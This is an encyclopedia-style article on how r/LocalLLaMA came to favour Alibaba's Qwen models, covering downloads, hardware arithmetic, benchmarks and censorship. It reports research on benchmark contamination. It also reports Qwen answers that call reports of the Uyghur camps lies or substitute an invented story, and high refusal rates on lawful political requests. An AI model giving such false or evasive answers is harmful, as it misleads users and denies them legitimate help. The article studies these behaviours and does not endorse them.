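# r/LocalLLaMA and the rise of Alibaba's Qwen models

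## How did a forum named after Meta's Llama come to favour Qwen?

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the website Reddit for people who run large language models on their own computers instead of paying a company to run them. It opened in March 2023 and took its name from LLaMA (later written Llama), the family of models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had begun releasing that year. Qwen is a rival family from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. By the spring of 2026 Qwen had become the family that members of r/LocalLLaMA and similar forums recommended most broadly, and its models had about twice as many recorded downloads as Llama's.

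Llama and most Qwen models have open weights, which means anyone can download and run them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that a computer uses to generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Model names usually give the number of parameters in billions, so a 7B model has about seven billion. The main limit for home users is VRAM, the memory on a graphics card, because a model runs at full speed only if it fits there. Members get around this limit with quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but lowers quality somewhat. They usually share the quantized models as GGUF files, the format that the free program llama.cpp reads.

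### What members wanted from a local model

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied the forum's first two years. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025 and used a computer to sort the posts into topics. They then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the most-discussed threads in topics related to openness, adoption and development (elsewhere the paper gives 124 posts). The study is good evidence of the reasons members gave, but not of how many members held each one, because busy threads are not a random sample and a single researcher coded them. It ends before Qwen3 came out, and it does not rank models.

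Members repeatedly cited control as a reason to run models locally. One complained that unannounced changes to a company's service had broken a working setup. Another used a model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside firm. Some wanted to avoid the safety filters of commercial chatbots, for uses such as horror fiction and erotic role-play. Members disagreed about cost. One estimated that processing eight billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, against $400 through the cheapest paid service, while another calculated that a new Apple machine would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. Members also found local models hard to install, weaker overall than closed models, and often poor in languages other than English.

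Nothing on that list ties a user to Meta. Members argued over whether Llama deserved to be called open source, since Meta withheld the training data and attached conditions to the licence. Lee and colleagues distinguish purists, who wanted the term kept strict, from pragmatists, who cared what a release let them do and were grateful to Meta for giving away anything. A pragmatist has no reason to turn down better weights from another company. Alibaba, which also published weights without the training data, could expect a similar welcome from them.

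Changing models was also easy. Lee and colleagues found that members put much of their effort into tools that outlast any single model. For instance, after software updates had repeatedly broken older model files, members backed GGUF as a stable standard. Once someone has converted a Qwen model to GGUF, it runs in the same program as a Llama model, so users only have to download it to switch. Earlier research on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had described users there as nomads who move on whenever a newer model outperforms the last.

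People outside the forum paid attention to which models its users moved to. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, named the r/LocalLLaMA comments section as one of only two evaluations of language models worth trusting. The other was Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

### From the first weights to Qwen3

Alibaba's main open releases of text models up to Qwen3 were these:

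| Release | Date | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | August to December 2023 | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B, 57B-A14B |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B |
| QwQ | November 2024 (preview), March 2025 | 32B |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B |

A name such as 30B-A3B indicates a mixture-of-experts model, in this case one that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. The others are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

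The first Qwen had little impact. Alibaba's engineers had based its architecture on Llama's, and hobbyists building on an open model generally started from Llama or from the early models of the French company Mistral. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a statistical survey of open models, counted derivatives, which are models made by further training or otherwise altering a released one. In January 2024, 1% of new derivatives were based on Qwen.

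Alibaba released Qwen2 in the first week of June 2024, with much better scores. AI News' *qwen 2 beats llama 3 and we dont know how* (2024), an issue of a newsletter that summarises AI discussion on Reddit and elsewhere, listed a result of 64.4 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, against 56.2 for Llama 3. The newsletter's editors were impressed but complained that Alibaba had published no details of the training data. Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the model sixth of the 59 in the group's index at the time of release. Members of r/LocalLLaMA were comparing favourite open models that week, and the newsletter picked out Command-R for questions about documents, LLaVA for images and a version of Llama 3 for long texts. Qwen2's absence from this selection proves little because the model was only hours old, but no earlier Qwen model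 was included either. By September the mood was warmer, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) noted "really positive buzz" around Qwen2-VL, a version that could read images, and linked to a thread on the forum.

The larger shift came with Qwen2.5, later that month. AI News' *not much happened today* (2024), covering 18 and 19 September, described a thread by a member who had just replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Qwen2.5 32B and found the smaller model better at web search, question answering and help with writing. The post had a score of 122 (upvotes minus downvotes). The member had one Nvidia P40, an old data-centre card with 24 GB of VRAM, and had to compress Llama to roughly two bits per parameter to run it, but Qwen only to about four. In another thread in the same issue, members gave a rule of thumb that a larger model stays ahead of a smaller one down to about three bits per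 parameter and may get sharply worse below that. The test is therefore weak evidence about the original models, but it compared the options available to anyone with a 24 GB card.

Five days later, AI News' *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* (2024) summarised a 127-comment thread titled "How did Qwen do it?". Members credited the training data, which ran to as many as 18 trillion tokens. Some had switched from a popular 70B Llama derivative to the 32B Qwen, which they found faster and at least as good. Several ranked the 72B Qwen above the biggest models from Mistral and Cohere for most work.

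Other users in the same thread found the 72B model worse than its rivals at writing stories, and some objected that the Qwen2.5 models knew too little about popular culture. Defenders thought skill at specialised tasks justified that gap, but the critics replied that a rounded model needs general knowledge. In a thread about a Google research paper, commenters noticed that Qwen's 72B model could solve all eight of the mathematics problems under discussion. They suspected contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, which inflates a model's score. The developer of Unsloth, a tool for further training, also found wrong end-of-text markers and chat templates that could ruin a training run, and Unsloth uploaded corrected copies of the files. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote the newsletter summaries that these accounts rely on, so the paraphrases of what people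 argued are less reliable than the thread titles, scores and comment counts.

Coding widened Qwen's appeal. In November 2024, before the release of a 32B coding model, AI News recorded a forum thread called "New qwen coder hype" with a score of 216. After the model's release, Willison (2024) ran it on a Mac and thought the excitement was "well deserved".

QwQ, whose preview appeared the same month, was Alibaba's first open reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The finished QwQ-32B followed on 5 March 2025. Alibaba itself reported that it performed as well as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with about twenty times as many parameters (671 billion). QwQ-32B was small enough to interest home users. On the day of release, Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, listed GGUF versions of between 17.2 and 34.8 GB, the smallest of which would fit on a 24 GB card.

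Qwen3 came out at the end of April 2025, the same month as Llama 4. Willison (2025), in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, called it "hotly anticipated" and judged that its dense models covered the full spectrum of useful sizes, from two that should run on an iPhone to one that left room to spare on a 64 GB Mac. Members were still recommending Qwen3 almost a year later. On 4 March 2026, one suggested the July 2025 version of Qwen3 4B to someone who had asked which models ran well on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. In another thread that week, a member reported going back to Qwen3 8B after trying the newer Qwen3.5 27B.

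### Downloads, derivatives and what they leave out

Forum threads show what some people preferred on a given day, but download counts give a longer view. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. By their count, Qwen had passed Llama in cumulative downloads by the start of September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. Over the next six months Qwen added about 617 million downloads, reaching 942.1 million by the start of March 2026, while Llama added about 152 million, reaching 476.0 million.

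Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so these figures don't show how many people use a model. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time. Lambert and Brand warn that this inflates the figures most for small models, where Qwen is strongest. In February 2026, six small Qwen models, from Qwen3 0.6B to 8B, drew 32.9 million downloads, about a fifth of Qwen's total for the month. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people counts only once. Lambert and Brand also filtered suspicious spikes out of the data up to July 2025 but not out of the later months, when most of Qwen's growth occurred. Qwen would probably still lead under a stricter count, but the exact ratio might be different.

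Qwen's lead is clearest among people who download models. DeepSeek led on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running in data centres. In January 2026 DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the tokens going through open models on the service, and the phone maker Xiaomi's models handled 27.2%. Llama had held 37.4% a year earlier but was no longer among the ten models for which OpenRouter supplied figures. People who rent an open model can pick a very large one, and DeepSeek specialises in those.

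Making a derivative is closer to a deliberate choice, because someone has to pick a parent model and work on it. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand call Qwen2.5 the pivotal release. They write that Qwen became the leading parent model as early as June 2024, but attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got past their filter. The autumn of 2024 is therefore the safer date for the start of the climb. Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads only a year later, because the totals still included Llama's earlier downloads.

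The derivative counts also leave out GGUF conversions, the files that r/LocalLLaMA members mostly use. Lambert and Brand had good reason to exclude them, because a conversion repackages the same model and popular small models attract dozens of them. But a member who downloads a volunteer's GGUF copy of Qwen adds nothing to the derivative figures and probably nothing to the download totals, which follow the original releases. The statistics mostly describe developers who load or retrain the original weights. Many forum members do that too, and the download and derivative trends agree, but neither figure directly measures the forum's preferences.

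In a smaller dataset, Qwen led Llama at only one of two model sizes. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared two pairs of official models of similar size by counting the follow-up models that other people had built on each. They used entries up to March 2025 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face table of test results for open models. Llama 3 8B had 287 follow-ups and Qwen2 7B had 33. Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5 3B had 207 and Llama 3.2 3B had 55.

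Llama's lead in the middle sizes and Qwen's in the small ones may reflect the arrival of Qwen2.5 more than any difference in size, because the pairs also differ in age. Llama 3 and Qwen2 date from the spring and early summer of 2024, and the two 3B models from that September. Jin and colleagues did not compare Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The leaderboard is also incomplete, since it holds only models that someone submitted for testing. Even so, 287 against 33 is hard to reconcile with Qwen already being the default in June 2024, and is another reason to distrust that month's spike.

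Follow-up models matter to home users because they often outperform the models they are built on. Jin and colleagues found that, across the leaderboard's six tests, the best follow-up models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases in their size class, with the widest margin among models under 10B parameters. A family that attracts more tinkerers therefore offers its users more good variants, which may in turn draw in more users.

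### Recommendations in 2026

Latent.Space's *Top Local Models List*, published on 14 April 2026, ranks models by what local users were "actually recommending" to one another and not by benchmark scores alone. The newsletter's editors read r/LocalLLaMA, the smaller r/LocalLLM and similar forums almost daily. None of the six entries in their ranking was a Llama model. Qwen3.5, released that February, came first as the most broadly recommended family across uses. Google's Gemma 4 was second, with strong recent interest in its smaller versions. It was followed by GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, MiniMax's M2 models for work that involves operating other software, DeepSeek V3.2, and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, which the editors described as a practical option though not the mainstream favourite. For writing code, they found an "overwhelming consensus" for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

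The editors based the list on their own reading of several forums, without counting votes or threads. Opinion on r/LocalLLaMA itself was more mixed. In early March one member called Qwen3.5 "super impressive" after testing it as the coordinator of a group of software agents, while others were asking how to stop the 35B version from reasoning at length. One poster argued that the 122B model had basically no advantage over the 35B. A member who used both for web design disagreed, ranking the 122B first, the dense 27B second and the 35B last.

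Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen3.8, whose open versions appeared in August 2026. The largest has 2.4 trillion parameters, far too many to run on home hardware. A dense 27B model followed two days later, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out at the end of the month. Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. Willison ran heavily quantized copies of it, in files of more than 70 GB, on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine for AI work.

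Gemma 4 remains a serious competitor at the sizes most people can run. One user reported that Qwen3.8 27B was only the second local model to solve their private reasoning problem, after Gemma 4, and that it took twelve and a half minutes and five times as many tokens as Gemma 4. Two other rivals, Laguna and Muse Glimmer, failed it, though the user found them useful for other tasks.

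## Why do Qwen models work well on a home computer?

Whether a model is usable at home depends first on how much memory its parameters take up and how many of them the computer must read to produce each token. Alibaba has released Qwen models in sizes that fit common graphics cards, and some use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

### Memory and speed

A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its parameter count in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight because a byte has eight bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, so a dense 32B model takes up 64 GB. Quantized to an average of 4.5 bits, it takes up 32 × 4.5 / 8 = 18 GB and fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

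The other 6 GB has to hold the conversation. For each token of the text so far, the model's attention layers, which look back at earlier text, store numbers called keys and values. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the dense 32B model has 64 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values. Each set has 128 keys and 128 values, so at 16 bits per number, the whole model stores about 0.26 MB per token. Six gigabytes would therefore hold about 23,000 tokens, and somewhat fewer in practice because the software also needs memory.

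To produce each token, the computer has to read every parameter it uses from memory, which on home hardware usually takes longer than the calculations. The maximum speed is therefore the memory bandwidth (gigabytes delivered per second) divided by the gigabytes read per token. Ordinary desktop memory delivers about 80 GB/s, which limits the dense 32B model to about 4 tokens a second, slower than most people read. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, or about 1.7 GB, so its limit is about 47 tokens a second. It still needs about 17 GB of memory, because any of its 30 billion parameters may be needed for the next token.

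The same sums for other Qwen3 models, all at 4.5 bits per parameter, give:

| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Top speed at 80 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 2.3 GB | 2.3 GB | 36 tokens/s |
| 8B | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 18 tokens/s |
| 14B | 7.9 GB | 7.9 GB | 10 tokens/s |
| 32B | 18 GB | 18 GB | 4 tokens/s |
| 30B-A3B | 17 GB | 1.7 GB | 47 tokens/s |
| 235B-A22B | 132 GB | 12.4 GB | 6 tokens/s |

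These speeds are upper limits, and real ones can be far lower. For InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, the hobbyist Mark Bartlett timed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a 24 GB card with a bandwidth of 936 GB/s. At about five bits per parameter, the limit would be roughly 490 tokens a second, but Bartlett measured 173. The formula leaves out the time needed to read the stored keys and values and do the calculations, as well as software delays.

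Speculative decoding can exceed the limit. A small drafting component predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. In tests by vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models on servers, the gain varied with the model, the drafting method and the task. The technique seems less dependable for mixture-of-experts models, perhaps because the predicted tokens use different parameters, so more of them have to be read. Bartlett found that drafting slowed Qwen4-35B-A3B down on the 3090, while Hugging Face measured a 22% speed-up for the same model on an Apple M5 Mac.

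### What a mixture-of-experts model gives up

Each layer of a dense model contains a large block of parameters that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. The two mixture-of-experts models in Qwen3 have 128 experts per layer and use eight for each token. That is a sixteenth of the experts, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its parameters because every token also passes through the attention layers and other shared parts.

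The saving comes with some loss of quality. Alibaba's engineers found that their mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters. By that ratio, Qwen3-30B-A3B should match a dense model of about 15B while taking up twice the memory. This is consistent with one forum member's ranking of the dense Qwen3.5 27B above the 35B mixture-of-experts version for web design.

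The better choice therefore depends on the machine. A 24 GB graphics card has little memory, but it is fast enough to run a dense 27B or 32B model comfortably. A Mac or a desktop with plenty of slower memory is better suited to a mixture-of-experts model. Users can also split such a model, keeping the attention layers on the card and the experts in ordinary memory. When Bartlett did this with Qwen4-35B-A3B, the model used only 3.5 GB of VRAM and still produced 42 tokens a second, compared with 127 when every layer was on the card.

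### A size for most machines, and how Alibaba trained the small ones

Qwen2.5 came in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, and Qwen3 in eight from 0.6B to 235B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba brought back the 3B, 14B and 32B sizes, which Qwen2 lacked, because they suited people with limited hardware and few other developers offered them. Alibaba also published quantized versions. Most of the Qwen2.5 models and all of the Qwen3 models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

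A range of sizes is only useful if the small models are good, and Alibaba tried to improve them mainly through the training data. It grew from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Alibaba used older Qwen models to prepare data for newer ones. For Qwen2.5, the older models scored candidate texts for quality and wrote training examples in mathematics, code and general knowledge. For Qwen3, a Qwen vision model extracted text from PDF documents, and other Qwen models wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

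Alibaba also reduced the share of its training data about online shopping, social media and entertainment, and increased the share of science, technology and academic writing. Its engineers judged that the first three subjects took up too much of the web, often in repetitive or machine-generated text. This change probably helps explain why forum members found Qwen2.5 strong at technical work but weak on popular culture.

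Alibaba also improved its smaller Qwen3 models through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of its large ones. In one form, the small model learns from answers the large model has already written. In the other, the small model writes its own answers and learns to bring its choice of each token closer to the large model's. Alibaba's engineers found that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and took less computing power.

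Alibaba compared its models before chat training and found that each dense Qwen3 model from 1.7B to 32B roughly matched the next size up in Qwen2.5. The 32B scored 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1 for the older 72B, and 72.1 against 65.9 on the coding test EvalPlus. The 72B stayed ahead on MMLU, an easier and broader knowledge test, by 86.1 to 83.6. At 4.5 bits per weight, the 72B needs about 40 GB of memory, more than most hobbyists have on a single graphics card, while the 32B needs about 18 GB.

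### Coding and reasoning scores

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the first Qwen model to rival leading closed models on a coding test while fitting on a home computer's graphics card. In November 2024 Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider, found that it solved 74% of Aider's 133 programming exercises. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 71%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 84%.

By Alibaba's figures, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 79.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, close to the 79.8% scored by the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-30B-A3B then reached 80.4% with about a tenth of QwQ's active parameters. Using fewer active parameters speeds up generation, which matters because a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. On a computer with memory bandwidth of 80 GB/s, that takes at least 38 minutes with QwQ and at least three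 and a half minutes with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 also let users switch the reasoning off.

Smaller models have since caught up on some tests but not on others. Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model, needs about 5 GB, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is more than ten times its size. In Qwen's own results, the smaller model led by 81.7 to 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The OpenAI model led by 82.7 to 65.6 on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems.

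The online summary *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists the model's scores as 73.4 on SWE-bench, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and 51.5 on Terminal-Bench, which tests completing tasks by typing commands. Such scores go out of date quickly. Terminal-Bench's designers, for example, have since released harder versions, and the newer Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 21.2 on version 4.1.

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into an index. The firm's *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model scored 52 on version 4.1.1, the highest among 135 open models with between 4B and 40B parameters, whose median was 9. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5, which consists of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on this harder version, according to the firm's *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the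 Intelligence Index* (2026). That equals the score of Nanbeige4.3-33B, from a Chinese recruitment company, and is well above the 6 scored by Meta's similarly sized Muse Glimmer.

The 27B model's weakness is its long answers. It wrote an average of 110,000 tokens per task on version 5. A 3090 running it at 4.5 bits without drafting would need about half an hour to write that many, even at top speed.

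### Qwen4-35B-A3B

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open model of its Qwen4 generation, on 4 December 2026. It accepts text, images and video. The fullest account of its design is PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), a post on the forum of a Korean group for users of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 experts. A router sends each token to eight of them, and a shared expert also processes every token. Alibaba says the model has 3 billion active parameters, while Hugging Face says it has about 3.8 billion.

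The parameter count in the model's name excludes a table of 20 billion parameters for n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. When a familiar pair or triple of tokens appears, the model looks up the matching row of the table. Each lookup needs only a few rows, so the table can stay in ordinary memory or even on a solid-state disk. Including the table and a 2-billion-parameter drafting component, the full model has about 57 billion parameters.

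This makes the download larger than a buyer might expect. Bartlett's 4-bit copy took up 35.2 GB, including 11.5 GB for the table. The rest fitted on the 3090 with room for a 32,000-token conversation, and reading the table from disk instead of memory reduced the speed only from 127 to 124 tokens a second. Forcing the table onto the card was possible only with a 1-bit version of the model, and it cut that version's speed from 139 tokens a second to about two. The model ran at 34 tokens a second on a 12 GB RTX 3060, with the experts of 24 layers in ordinary memory. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from the company that makes the training tool, recommends a 3-bit version for machines with 18 GB, though only for short conversations.

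The other major change is in how the model uses earlier text. Three out of four layers keep a running summary that takes the same amount of memory however long the conversation gets. Every fourth layer can look up individual tokens. A small component puts earlier tokens into groups of four, scores the groups and picks up to 512 of them, so the layer works with about 2,000 tokens even when the text is much longer. The design supports texts of just over a million tokens, but home users will often run out of memory first.

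On the 3090, Qwen4-35B-A3B ran at 73% of the speed of its predecessor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but Alibaba promises better answers on the same class of hardware. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* that, by the company's own figures, the model beats the popular dense model of the previous generation on 10 of 12 tests. It beats the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six of the 12 and loses on the other six, by the widest margin on the coding test FrontierCode, where it scored 16.1 to the larger model's 27.1.

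### Has Alibaba tuned Qwen to the tests?

Forum members had suspected contamination since Qwen2.5, and two papers in 2025 gave them more reason to. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. The model reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions. This pattern is hard to explain unless the MATH-500 questions were in its training data.

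In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning, which normally rewards correct answers, but gave out the rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong ones. Llama models, and OLMo models from the American institute Ai2, mostly gained little or nothing when rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

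The two teams explain this differently. Shao and colleagues attribute it to Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems in Python code, which tended to give better answers. Even random rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to more than 90%. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorized the problems, so they repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu replied that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, had understated the models' starting scores. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

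The completion test is the stronger evidence of contamination because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the training. But it concerns a specialised mathematics model and an old set of problems that anyone could find online. It cannot show whether Alibaba included the problems on purpose, or how much contamination affects the general models that most forum members run.

A later result counts against memorisation as the main explanation for Qwen's scores. Alibaba tested the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on two rounds of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament. The model scored 63.1 on the February 2025 problems and 73.8 on the November problems, which did not exist when Alibaba released it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, released that August, scored 76.7 and 81.8, so the November problems were probably easier. If Qwen had memorised the February problems, it should have gained less than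 gpt-oss-20B, but it gained more. However, Alibaba ran these tests itself, and two contests are a small sample.

A company can also favour certain tests without leaking any questions, by training on similar tasks and choosing which results to publish. Qwen4-35B-A3B shows some sign of this. It draws with the larger Flash-Next on Alibaba's 12 tests, but Artificial Analysis gives it 24.7 points and Flash-Next 28.5, as PyTorchKR notes. Qwen3.8 27B has held up better. After the switch to harder tests, it still shared the highest score among the models of its size that Artificial Analysis compared in November 2026.

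### The gap to closed models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index in early November 2026 with a score of 58 (Blake, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58*). Blake does not name the index version, but Artificial Analysis was already using version 5 that month. If the scores are comparable, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored well under half as high as Opus 5.5.

Some of the shortfall is in factual knowledge. Qwen3.8 27B correctly answered 17% of the questions on the index's test of factual recall. When it did not know the answer, it guessed 29% of the time and otherwise mostly declined. A small model has less room to store facts, and extra reasoning cannot recover a fact the model never learned, though web search can help.

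Forum members describe a similar gap in coding. The Lurk Report, a newsletter, reviewed a month of discussion on r/LocalLLaMA after the release of Qwen3.6. Its review, *Local LLMs are ready for real work. The trust model is not*, quotes a warning that newcomers would find Qwen3.6 27B "falls far short of Sonnet, let alone Opus", two of Anthropic's Claude models. Another member had given up on local models for coding after comparing them with the hosted tools they used at work. One person replied that the forum had given them "unrealistic expectations" too. Another asked about the member's hardware, settings and coding software, since a poor setup can make a good model look bad.

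## Does Chinese government censorship shape Qwen's answers, and do local users mind?

Qwen models refuse some questions about Chinese politics and answer others with the government's position, even when they run on a home computer with no connection to Alibaba. How often this happens depends on the topic, the language and the version of the model.

### What Chinese law requires

The main legal source is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to research and development or tools that a company uses only internally.

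The 2024 article *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, quotes the main duties. Services must "uphold core socialist values" and must not produce content that "subverts state authority" or threatens national security. Before a public release, developers must also undergo a security evaluation and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies.

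The rule binds Alibaba because it runs a public chat service on Qwen models. It does not bind someone outside China who downloads Qwen for private use, since they are not offering a service to the Chinese public. Alibaba can comply by filtering the service's output, training the model to avoid forbidden content, or both. Only the training affects people who run the weights at home.

### Filters on the hosted service

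Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 sensitive queries to Chinese chat services, including Qwen's, and examined the traffic between the services and the user's browser. They found blocks on the user's question, the service's web search, and the model's answer. Some services blocked an answer only after sending nearly all of it to the user's computer, though the browser never displayed it. A home user running the same weights would have seen that answer, because the service, rather than the model, suppressed it.

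People who test a model through an online service can mistake a filter for something the model learned. In 2024 ChinaTalk compared four Chinese chatbots on Hugging Face with the versions on their own Chinese platforms, where the regulator's controls apply more strictly. It found that tighter control somewhat reduced the chatbots' ability to answer open-ended questions.

### Qwen2 in English and Chinese

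For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin (2024) ran Qwen2 7B locally, which avoided the filter. Lin, who trains Japanese-language models, was considering building on Qwen2 and wanted to know how heavily Alibaba had censored it. With suggestions from ChatGPT and Claude, Lin collected about 95 questions that the model reliably refused in English. They covered the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and other protests, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region), civil rights, and ways around China's internet controls.

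The number of refusals fell by more than 80% when Lin asked the same questions in Chinese. This exaggerates the difference, because Lin had picked questions that the model refused in English. The Chinese answers were also often worse than a refusal. The model always declined to answer in English about the detention camps for Uyghurs, but in Chinese it called reports of the camps a complete lie spread by people with bad intentions. Lin also asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The model refused to answer in English. In Chinese it told an unrelated story about a woman who escaped an arranged marriage in the 1930s, and a reader who had never heard of the case would have had no reason to doubt it.

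Most of this behaviour probably came from chat training, in which a developer teaches a model how to respond to users. Lin saw little or no sign of the behaviour in models that other people had built on Qwen2's base version, which Alibaba releases without that training.

### How later versions differ

Later versions answer some of these questions more openly and others less so. In November 2024, users of the technology site Hacker News discussed Qwen2.5-Coder's account of the Tiananmen protests in the thread *Qwen2.5-coder on the events occurring during the Tiananmen Square protests*. The answer mentioned arrests, executions and the government's continued suppression of discussion of the subject. A user who asked in Mandarin got a nearly identical reply.

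Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026, did much worse on that subject in a hobbyist's tests. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, the description page of a derivative model, includes results for Alibaba's unaltered model. The unaltered model failed all three attempts at each of six questions about Tiananmen, and at others about Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and Hong Kong's national security law. But it passed all three times on the Xinjiang camps, the Uyghur birth rate and the status of Taiwan. It failed another question about Xinjiang, so the wording may matter as much as the topic.

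These tests are small, the hobbyist set the pass marks, and answers can change from one attempt to the next. A similar page for an earlier model, *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA*, warns that the same question can produce a whitewash, a refusal or the truth on different runs. Lin had seen this in Qwen2, which gave government talking points twice and refused once when asked the same question about the Uyghurs. A single screenshot of a good or bad answer is therefore weak evidence about any Qwen model.

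### Tests on Taiwan and political organising

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, and Qwen2.5 72B passed three in Chinese and two in English. Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and failed automatically if it contained certain phrases, including "One China principle", so a neutral explanation of Beijing's position could fail. Qwen and two other Chinese model families scored lower in English than in Chinese, which Ko argues suggests propaganda aimed at foreigners, but Qwen2.5's scores differ by only one question.

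Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a design that depends less on anyone's view of the right answer. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each had three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, which were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

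| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

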